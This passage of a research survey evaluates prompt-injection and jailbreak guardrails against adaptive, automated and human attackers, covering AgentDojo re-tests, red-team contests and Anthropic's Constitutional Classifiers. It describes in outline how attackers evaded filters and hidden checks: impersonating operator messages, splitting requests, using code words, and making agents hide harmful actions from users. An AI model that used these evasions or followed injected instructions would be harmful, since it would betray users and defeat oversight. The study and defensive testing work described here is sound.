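| Protect AI detector | Filter | AgentDojo | 15% | 90% | Search |
| PromptGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | 26% | 94% | Search |
| PIGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | 0% | 71% | Search |
| Model Armor | Filter | AgentDojo | 28% | 90% | Search |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | OpenPromptInject | Almost no missed attacks | Every case tested | Reinforcement learning |
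| MELON | Hidden check | AgentDojo | 0% to 23%, depending on the model | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design | Search |

Some of the low earlier rates have little to do with the guardrail. The 1% for Spotlighting comes from adding it to MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted the fixed attack in 95% of cases. The detailed results give 4% for Prompt Sandwiching on the same model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack worked in 30% of cases with no guardrail, 28% with Spotlighting, 28% with Model Armor and 26% with PromptGuard. The fixed attack alone would have shown a buyer that these three guardrails did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided that somebody ran it on that model both with and without them.

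### Why each family failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are based on the assumption that an injection distracts the model from the user's task, so both emphasize that task. The successful attacks instead presented the attacker's task as something the assistant had to finish before it could help the user. Emphasizing the user's task does not protect against this.

RPO failed because its wording stopped the old attacks it was tuned against but not new ones. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked on models with these prompt-based guardrails and those that worked on the same models without them.

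The training-based guardrails also had trouble with unfamiliar attacks. StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions in a part of the input reserved for data. The attacker learned to write text there that looked like a message from the system's operator, and the model obeyed it. Image researchers had already found that training on prepared attacks gives little protection against new ones. Searching for new attacks at every step of training did help, but only against the kinds of attack the search covered.

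Filters are themselves neural networks, so an attacker can optimize against the filter and the main model at once. Many of the successful injections also looked like routine office notes about logging a change or confirming a list, so a filter could not block them without raising more false alarms.

The hidden checks did no better, even when the attacker didn't know about them. The attacker got past Data Sentinel by redefining the assigned task without openly replacing it, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no guardrail. MELON compares the agent's normal run with a summarizing run. An attacker who didn't know this still succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B using the search attack, because some candidates happened to trigger the tool call only in the normal run. Once Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a description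 of MELON, it quickly found text that gives one instruction during a summary and another otherwise, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping MELON's design secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, which helps but is not much protection for a product to rely on.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on guardrails for agents and traces the gap to two causes. Existing guardrails judge each piece of outside text separately instead of checking whether the agent's next action serves the user's task. Guardrails based on training also stay brittle if the training attacks cover too few strategies. The first cause is particularly relevant to the filters above, because a request to email a coordinator is suspicious only if the user didn't want an email sent.

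### The guardrail and the model underneath

Nasr and colleagues tested several models with seven of the guardrails and without an added guardrail. The table shows the results for two of the models. "Tasks completed" is the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that the agent finished, and "attacks" is the share of test cases in which the search attack worked.

| Added guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks | GPT-5 Mini: tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: attacks |
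|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 76% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 75% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 90% | 42% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 54% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 77% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 61% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 89% | 66% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini is perhaps the clearest example of the gap between static and adaptive tests. It was tested with no protection beyond whatever OpenAI had built into the model. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on it, but the search attack worked in 75% of cases.

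Some guardrails did help, though. PIGuard lowered the attack rate by at least 26 points on every model, but with the loss of nearly half the ordinary tasks on Gemini. Spotlighting seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini a good deal, lowering the rate from 75% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Nasr and colleagues that prompt-based guardrails add no robustness. With 80 scenarios the margin of error is around 10 points, so that fall is probably too large to be sampling noise, but the apparent rise to 81% with the Protect AI detector may well be noise. The search can also vary a lot between runs, and each test case was run only once. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

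They write that all the filters substantially harm an agent's usefulness, but in their results PromptGuard lowered Gemini's by only about two points, and it stopped very little. None of these filters strongly resisted the search while leaving ordinary work largely unaffected.

Successful attacks took few queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no guardrail and 46 with PIGuard, the highest figure for that model. On GPT-5 Mini, the medians ranged from 38 to 110. These medians exclude test cases where the attack never worked, so they make the guardrails look somewhat weaker than they were. Still, an attack that succeeds within 50 tries doesn't require an intelligence service's budget, though it does require feedback after each try.

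### Limits of the study

The success rates in the main table cannot be used to rank the guardrails, because they measure different things on different benchmarks. An attack on StruQ succeeds if the model prints a phrase chosen by the attacker, while an attack on Circuit Breakers succeeds if the model gives harmful help. Both rates are at or near 100%.

Nasr and colleagues mostly tested one guardrail at a time, while products often stack several. They say their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but they report few numbers. In their closest test of stacking, they added a guardrail to MetaSecAlign, and the attack success rate fell from 96% to 84% with MELON, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. These rates were still far above those the developers had reported for single guardrails. The study also left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text,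 because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them.

Model Armor is the only proprietary product among the twelve. Google can change it at any time and outsiders cannot inspect it, so its 90% result applies to the version on sale in 2025. The generous assumptions about computing power matter most for the reinforcement-learning attacks, which used 160 attempts per test case and also trained a model. The attacker could see the filters' confidence scores, which probably made the search easier than it would be for a stranger emailing a military office.

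The other half of the study was a contest with human attackers. It provides a useful check on the automated attacks because people solved cases that the search attack missed.

### How far automated judges distort the rates

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested automated judges on 596 answers that people had labeled. A classifier trained for the job had a precision of 0.835 (the share of the answers it flagged that were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful answers that it flagged). Three general chat models used as judges had precisions between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

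The effect on a reported attack success rate follows directly. A judge correctly flags the true successes multiplied by its recall. Dividing that by its precision gives the total number it flags, so

$$\frac{\text{measured rate}}{\text{true rate}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

If attacks truly succeeded in 50% of cases, the classifier would report about 58%. The chat model with a recall of 0.06 would report between 3% and 4% for the very same answers. A vendor could therefore get a near-zero rate from a bad judge without having any guardrail at all. (Precision changes with the mix of answers, so the correction is exact only for a mix like the one in the test.)

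Judges can do even worse on answers produced by an attack. The human audit for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges were on average no better than chance under the unusual conditions that attacks create. The paper attributes some of the reported strength of best-of-N sampling to these errors. Hughes and colleagues checked their own results by hand, which should have removed most of the false alarms.

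An adaptive attack optimizes against the score, so it tends to find any flaw in how the score is calculated. In the tests of StruQ, the attacker model learned that repeating a phrase many times made the target likely to repeat it too, which earned high scores but revealed nothing about the guardrail. Nasr and colleagues noticed this and checked all their successful attacks by hand. This check removes false successes but doesn't find missed ones, so their reported success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

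Injection tests on agents mostly avoid the problem, since ordinary software can check whether an email was sent or a file was deleted. The AgentDojo results in the table are therefore somewhat more reliable than the HarmBench ones.

### Responses from the guardrails' developers

In the revised version of *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) report that attacks succeeded in 1.9% of AgentDojo test cases, but they concede that their model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks", citing Nasr and colleagues among others. They present the work as a first step and point to newer efforts to train against stronger attacks.

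An earlier adaptive test used GCG, with full white-box access, against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign. The attack succeeded in 47.1% of cases, compared with 98.1% on the same model without the defensive training. That is a real improvement, but the search attack later reached 96% with much less access. When an attack with less access does better, GCG may have got stuck, and Athalye and colleagues listed this as a warning sign for image classifiers. The two tests used different benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a generic gradient attack is a poor substitute for one designed around the guardrail.

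Developers of two of the other guardrails helped write the re-test study. Chawin Sitawarin helped create StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff wrote the description of Prompt Sandwiching that the study cites. They were in effect reporting that their own work had failed, which makes it harder to dismiss the study as an attack by rivals.

### PIArena

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), from Pennsylvania State University, also has guardrail developers on its team: a co-developer of Data Sentinel and the developers of PISanitizer, which tries to remove planted instructions before the model reads them. The team built a platform on which anyone can run the same attacks against different guardrails, and tested eight guardrails on 13 sets of tasks such as answering questions and summarizing reports. The planted instructions had realistic aims, such as inserting a phishing link or falsely telling the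 user that a subscription had expired.

Their adaptive attack is a compact version of the search described above. An attacker model rewrites the planted instruction using ten strategies. If none of the rewrites works, it revises them, making the text less conspicuous if the guardrail detected it and more forceful if the target model ignored it. The attack needs only black-box access, and the attacker model was Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop.

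The table gives averages over the 13 sets. Task performance is scored out of 100 with no attack present, and the attack columns show numbers of test cases.

| Guardrail | Task performance | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4% | 86% |
| SecAlign++ | 58 | 7% | 21% |
| DataFilter | 63 | 22% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 58% | 92% |
| Data Sentinel | 55 | 12% | 45% |
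| PromptGuard | 66 | 25% | 92% |
| Attention Tracker | 15 | 0% | 1% |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22% | 79% |

PISanitizer shows the widest gap between results against the fixed and adaptive attacks. Against the fixed attack, it is among the best guardrails on the list, with no loss of performance, but the adaptive attack gets past it in 86% of cases. Attention Tracker blocks nearly everything, including most legitimate work. SecAlign++, which like MetaSecAlign builds on an earlier training method called SecAlign, does best among the guardrails that leave the model usable, though it lowers performance by 16 points.

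Both studies tested PromptGuard and PIGuard and found similar attack success rates, 92% and 79% in the study by Geng and colleagues and 94% and 71% in the study by Nasr and colleagues. This agreement makes the results somewhat more credible because the teams used different tasks, models and attackers. Data Sentinel did better in the study by Geng and colleagues, at 45%. This may reflect a weaker attacker rather than a stronger guardrail, since a 4-billion-parameter model making a few revisions is much less capable than a trained attacker. Geng and colleagues relied on an automated judge, but they checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found 98% correct.

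The re-tests also included an injection that contains no instruction. The attacker adds false statements to the documents from which the model answers a question. The model gave the attacker's answer in 81% of cases with no guardrail, 81% with PIGuard, 82% with PromptArmor and 44% with Data Sentinel. Only Attention Tracker stopped the attack, but it also blocked all legitimate work on this set of questions. A guardrail that looks for commands will not find one in a false statement. Military offices that summarize outside reports have long faced this kind of deception, and a low injection rate is little evidence that a guardrail will protect a model from it.

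### Attacks over several rounds

Geng and colleagues studied add-on guardrails, mostly on one small model. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how much persistence helps attackers against large commercial models protected only by their built-in resistance and the instructions for the task. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as sorting support tickets without revealing a referral code. Each of the 945 contests lasted up to 15 rounds. The attacker could draw on all earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each round, as it would if someone kept opening new chat sessions.

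In the first round, attackers won 0% of contests against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%. The rates were still rising when the contests stopped. They are far lower than those in the tables above, but the attackers had only 15 rounds, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack.

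Jain and colleagues used three scenarios to check how much of the rise came from learning rather than from the extra tries. Attackers that could see their previous attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 tries but no memory won none, so the gain came from learning, at least in these scenarios.

Attack success rates varied widely by task, which the averages hid. In a follow-up with more contests, attackers got a secret password out of Opus in half of them but never persuaded it to accept a forged change to a reviewer's score. Against Gemini, they got the password in 5% of contests and succeeded with the forgery in 43%. A buyer could not tell from a single overall rate which of these weaknesses matters for the job at hand. A paragraph instructing the model to trust the original task over later additions eliminated successful forgeries but did not change the rate of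 password leaks.

Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks without letting the attacker adapt. The recorded attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, and in 12% against the other models. An attacker who cannot query a closed military network may still be able to practice on a public model. That practice would probably help if the network uses the same model, and help much less if it uses a different one, though attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. The low average across other models also helps to explain why a list of attacks collected from other models is such a weak test.

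None of these scenarios ran real tools. Another 2026 study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested nine guardrail configurations against an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The only one that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attempts, used ordinary application code to check each reply before the user received it.

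### Stronger attackers against stronger models

By late 2026 the fixed attacks of 2024 no longer worked on leading models, and many of the adaptive attacks from 2025 had become much less effective. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind asked whether the problem was therefore nearly solved. They replaced the single attacker with 16 agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes, saw a ranking of the best attempts so far, and could together query the target up to 320 times per scenario.

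Kurakin and colleagues wrote 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's aim is a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the user is booking a tutor. A harmful aim would have tested two things at once, because a model may fall for the injection and still refuse to do damage. Harmless aims avoid this problem, but the success rates may overstate how often the same attacks would achieve something harmful. The researchers also switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller test with those protections on, against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, their attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries, and the only comparable public tool succeeded in 2.

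With the protections off, the strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 99 of the 100 scenarios, and did equally well against three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in only 13% of scenarios within 150 queries, but still in 34% with the full budget. So training has made models considerably harder to hijack.

The attacker in those tests was Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the same swarm on an older Gemini Flash model, it failed against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios within 150 queries. A tester who used only the older model would have reported an attack success rate of zero, even though the attack was adaptive.

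## Contests and studies with human attackers

An automated attack may fail only because it is weak, so several research groups have also had people attack guarded models. People can hold a conversation, notice an odd reply and try attacks nobody programmed. They also differ greatly in skill and give up when they get bored, so a human attack success rate depends a good deal on who took part, what they could see and what they stood to win.

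### Professional red-teamers

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had professionals attack four guardrails against jailbreaks. The attackers worked for Scale AI, a company that tests models commercially, and most had tested at least three leading models before release. They used a chat window, saw only the finished replies and could take as many turns as they liked. They had up to 30 minutes per request to get harmful answers to 240 HarmBench requests. If the first attacker only partly succeeded, a second started afresh, and a third tried if a reviewer rejected an apparent success.

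A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all classified the answer as harmful. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that people had approved, so the success rates for human attackers are probably a little low.

All four guardrails are versions of the small open model Llama 3 8B. RR is the Circuit Breakers method from the re-tests above. LAT trains the model to behave well while its internal states are under attack, and DERTA trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Cygnet is a proprietary model from the security company Gray Swan. The percentages are shares of the 240 requests.

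| Guardrail | Best single automated attack | Any of the automated attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5% | 8% | 52% |
| LAT | 6% | 10% | 75% |
| DERTA | 35% | 68% | 88% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on every guardrail except Cygnet, whose automated figures come from its developers. Three of the four guardrails add a lot to the case for human testing, but DERTA adds little because it had already failed against the automated attacks. Cygnet had the best automated score of the four, yet people got past it more often than they got past RR, so a buyer comparing the two by automated score would have chosen the wrong one.

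The gap between human and automated attacks partly reflects the length of the conversations. The automated attacks each sent a single message, while 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that people are better attackers. They also note that human testing costs far more, though the average successful jailbreak took only 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the guardrail. The team published 537 of the successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive and export-controlled material.

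In a separate test, the red-teamers spent 240 hours on a model whose developers had tried to erase its knowledge of dangerous biology. They had no technical background in biosecurity, but their success rate at recovering answers to 43 questions was 26 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. One red-teamer, commenting as a user, found all the guardrails so restrictive that they would have looked for another product.

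### The contest against the re-tested guardrails

Nasr and colleagues ran a prompt injection contest alongside their automated tests, and it drew over 500 participants. Each challenge combined a user's task from AgentDojo with an attacker's task, and contestants wrote the text that the agent would read. They knew both tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls live, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a guardrail. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers about every guardrail in the system, so in this respect their contest tested guardrails less rigorously than they recommend.

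Software checked whether each attack had worked, and human judges heard appeals. A successful entry earned 5,000 points minus one point per token. The shortest successful entry on each challenge won $200, and the seven top scorers shared another $14,600. Rewarding shorter entries kept people working after their first success, but it makes the raw counts hard to interpret, because one person could submit many shortened versions of the same attack.

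The contestants produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 69 against MELON and 123 against the filters in their strictest setting. These counts prove that each guardrail can fail, but success rates per submission are a better measure of how hard each one was to beat. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a guardrail and 0.4% with MELON, so MELON made attacks much harder on that model.

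Attacks succeeded more often with some other guardrails in place. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, and the rate rose similarly with Spotlighting. People who had already solved the unguarded version of a challenge probably reused what they had learned, though Nasr and colleagues don't say so. The guardrails themselves are unlikely to have helped. Contestants also choose where to spend their effort, so a difference of this kind is weak evidence about a guardrail.

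### Pooled success and the single attacker

People and the automated search attack both tried 29 scenarios, each a combination of a guardrail, a model and a task. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison is fair evidence that the program missed some working attacks, but it compares hundreds of people with one run of one program.

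Pooling makes an enormous difference. Suppose 200 people each have a 2% chance of solving any given scenario. One of them, working alone through all 29, would on average solve fewer than one. Yet the chance that at least one of the 200 solves a given scenario is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{200} \approx 98\%$$

if they work independently. So a group of poor attackers can get a nearly perfect pooled score.

Only three contestants tried all 29 scenarios, and they spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two more than the search attack, and the other two did worse than the search attack. On this evidence, the best individual was roughly as successful as the search attack.

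Which figure matters depends on the opponent. The pooled figure is the better guide to whether a working attack exists, and it is the right one for jailbreaks that spread online, because everyone can use what one person discovers. The individual figure is closer to the danger from a lone criminal. An intelligence service falls between the two, since it can employ a team that shares notes but cannot easily give hundreds of people a live view of an agent on a closed military network.

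### Three large contests

Larger contests give a better idea of the success rate per attempt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan ran, sponsored by the UK government's AI Security Institute and several leading developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its sequel. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes another contest, led by Microsoft researchers, and includes all the attacks submitted.

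| Contest | Participants | Prize money | Attempts | Successes | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | About 3.4% |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 3.2% |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase, December 2024–February 2025 | 621 | Amount not given | 370,724 | About 3,000 | 0.8% |

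In the first Gray Swan contest, people attacked 22 anonymous models in 44 scenarios. The models acted as agents with simulated tools, and people could attack as the user or plant instructions in outside data. An automated judge gave a quick verdict, and government experts could hear appeals. Prizes rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed and being first to break a model. All 22 models failed repeatedly on every forbidden behavior.

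*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, calculated per user session instead of per attempt. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks by the user in 5.7%. The overall per-session and per-attempt rates differ by nearly a factor of four, so a buyer could read two very different figures for the same contest that are both correct.

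The sequel covered only prompt injection, on 13 models, and set a harder goal. The agent had to carry out a harmful action and then conceal it in its final answer to the user. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear and knew the exact action they had to cause. They could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judgment. Software usually checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an automated judge scored the concealment. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, so the results describe the models alone.

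Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But over about 12,000 attempts on Opus, contestants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and they succeeded against Gemini in all 37. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts until the end, so a longer contest would presumably have found more successful attacks.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed a selection of successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks that beat resistant models may therefore transfer better than the low average that Jain and colleagues measured between models. Someone preparing to attack an unknown military model would do well to practice on the most resistant public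 model available.

### A contest with layered guardrails

LLMail-Inject put contestants in a position closer to that of an outside attacker. They sent emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message. They knew which guardrails were in place and broadly how they worked, but they couldn't see the assistant's replies or the exact name of its email tool. After each attempt they learned only which steps had succeeded, such as evading detection or triggering the tool. Harder challenges and early solutions earned more points toward the cash prizes.

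Few attempts completed every step, partly because guardrails were more likely to detect the emails that triggered the email tool. About 19% of detected emails triggered the tool, compared with 4% of undetected ones. Instructions strong enough to make the model use the tool were apparently easier to spot.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also measured the share of teams that eventually beat each guardrail, which avoids giving extra weight to people who submit thousands of emails. In the hardest task, attackers had to make the assistant leak a figure from somebody else's email. With GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried got past Microsoft's commercial filter and 53% got past Spotlighting. The rate was 44% for TaskTracker, which looks for signs in a model's internal states that outside text has changed its task, and 32% for a language model that flagged suspicious emails. When all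 of them were used together, 17% of teams got through.

Averaged over the tasks, successful teams needed 89 attempts to get their first success against the commercial filter and 506 against the language model that flagged emails, though the number varied widely between teams. Most teams eventually beat the commercial filter, even with an attack success rate below 1% per attempt.

In a second phase in spring 2025, Microsoft strengthened the guardrails and blocked the earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them. Another 218 people joined, and contestants sent 90,916 more emails. None got past the full stack of guardrails on GPT-4o-mini. This is probably the best result for guardrails in any of the contests, and it came against people who knew what they faced. The phase lasted only five weeks, though, and the attackers could not see the assistant's replies. Microsoft also changed so much at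 once that nobody can tell which change mattered. In the first phase, the organizers allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of up to 5% on their test data, which would be a nuisance in an office that relies on email.

The collected emails are also a harder static test than the older benchmarks. When replayed unchanged, they succeeded against MetaSecAlign 32% of the time, far more often than AgentDojo's fixed attack. The variety of the human-written emails was enough to expose part of the weakness that adaptive attacks had found.

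### People and machines in late 2026

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that human attackers were often more successful than automated ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the newest direct comparison, found automated attackers more successful. Nasr also co-wrote that paper.

GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained against a changing population of defending models. It earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their work. The training took about as much compute as OpenAI's usual reinforcement-learning stage for a recent GPT-5 model.

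Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without testing it roughly matched the human contestants' average, and it did much better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red did better still and far outperformed the human contestants.

That is strong evidence that a well-funded program now beats the average contestant at writing an injection for a given scenario. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and the comparison was uneven. The human attacks had already been written for the contest, while GPT-Red could work on each scenario afresh and see the target's full response to each trial. The average is also a poor guide to how well the best contestants did. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would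 not consider.

The same paper reports that when OpenAI replayed the contest's attacks on GPT-5.6, which it had trained against GPT-Red, none truly succeeded. New attacks by GPT-Red on GPT-5.6 still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts.

Not every tester can get a system like GPT-Red. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated injection testing, attackers trained by reinforcement learning reach very high success rates but often need tens of thousands of training queries. A person can start attacking immediately. Developers also continue to pay for human attacks. Gray Swan has rerun its injection contest several times, most recently in August 2026, and several leading developers are sponsoring a larger public bug bounty, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes.

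Some researchers now combine human and automated attackers. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a guardrail that turns outside text into a picture before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in pictures. They paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks and also ran two automated attackers. They then tested six models against every attack that the experts or automated attackers had found, and counted a test case as lost if any attack worked. The guardrail reduced the share of lost cases from 98% to 10% on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 100% to 98% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

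## Tests of deployed models by developers and government bodies

Most of the guardrails in the studies above were tested alone, often on a small open model. A company that sells a model can combine several guardrails, ban accounts that repeatedly trigger them, and patch weaknesses soon after discovery. Developers and government bodies have attacked such products, or the models inside them, with more mixed results than in the re-tests of academic guardrails.

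### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers probably have the strongest published record against jailbreaks. They are filters around the model, designed only to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should allow and block. For example, it allows explanations of household chemicals and forbids advice on acquiring restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote many questions and answers in each category. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate further attacks. They trained two filters on the results, along with harmless questions to limit false alarms.

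The input filter reads the user's prompt. The output filter reads the reply as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the filter stops the reply. When a new kind of attack appears, Anthropic can revise the constitution and retrain the filters.

In the first version, the team built both the filters and the model they protected from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the filters were as large as the model. The re-tests used filters much smaller than the models they protected. The impossibility theorem of Ball and colleagues applies only to filters that run much faster than the model.

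Sharma and colleagues set out to stop *universal* jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They reason that an untrained person trying to build a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. If each of ten independent steps has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This reasoning makes sense for weapons, but an attacker who wants an agent to leak one file only has to succeed once, so a guardrail could pass Anthropic's test and still be much too weak to prevent the leak.

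### The 2025 bounty and public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 actively participated. They knew how the system was built and had two months to get answers to ten CBRN questions. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and a survey that the participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

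An answer qualified if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. None of the 113 reports had qualifying answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When an answer had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report had more than five. Many of the best reports relied on flaws in the automated judge instead of the filters, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers that scored points through length.

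One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter flagged the output. Testing the filter alone would not have revealed the error.

The robust prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was far too much. Sharma and colleagues then built new filters that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But nobody in the bounty had attacked the new filters, and the 10,000 attempts were a fixed set, although some had been written to get around filters of this kind.

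Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the research, describes a week-long public challenge in February 2025 with eight questions on chemical weapons. It counts 339 participants, which is also the number who got past the first question, and about 3,700 hours of work in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one that it judged borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

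Anthropic reasonably points out that the challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. An automated grader immediately showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real weapon-builder would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated users who kept triggering them and patched the weaknesses those users found. Still, participants in the public challenge broke the system in less than a week, although a closely related one had withstood thousands of hours of attempts in a closed bounty.

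### The later version and its costs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request in harmless-looking pieces through a long text and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, which the output filter could not decode because it processed the answer without the question.

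Such tricks can make the model less capable. Two attacks of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Because the size of the drop varied, attackers could probably find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

The researchers closed the gap with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. It used about 50% more computing than the old pair of filters. To save money, they put a smaller filter in front, which checked everything and passed only the suspicious traffic, about a tenth, to the larger one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the protected model already produces while writing its reply, so it adds almost no computing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate filter, and the system combines the two scores.

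The table shows how each system did against paid human attackers. A "high-risk" jailbreak gets more than five of eight CBRN questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal one gets all eight. Computation is measured relative to the old pair of filters.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Live traffic refused |
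|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings are impressive and the final system is practical to run, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker. At the old filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a roughly 12% chance of one or none. The protected model and some of the questions and payments also changed between tests.

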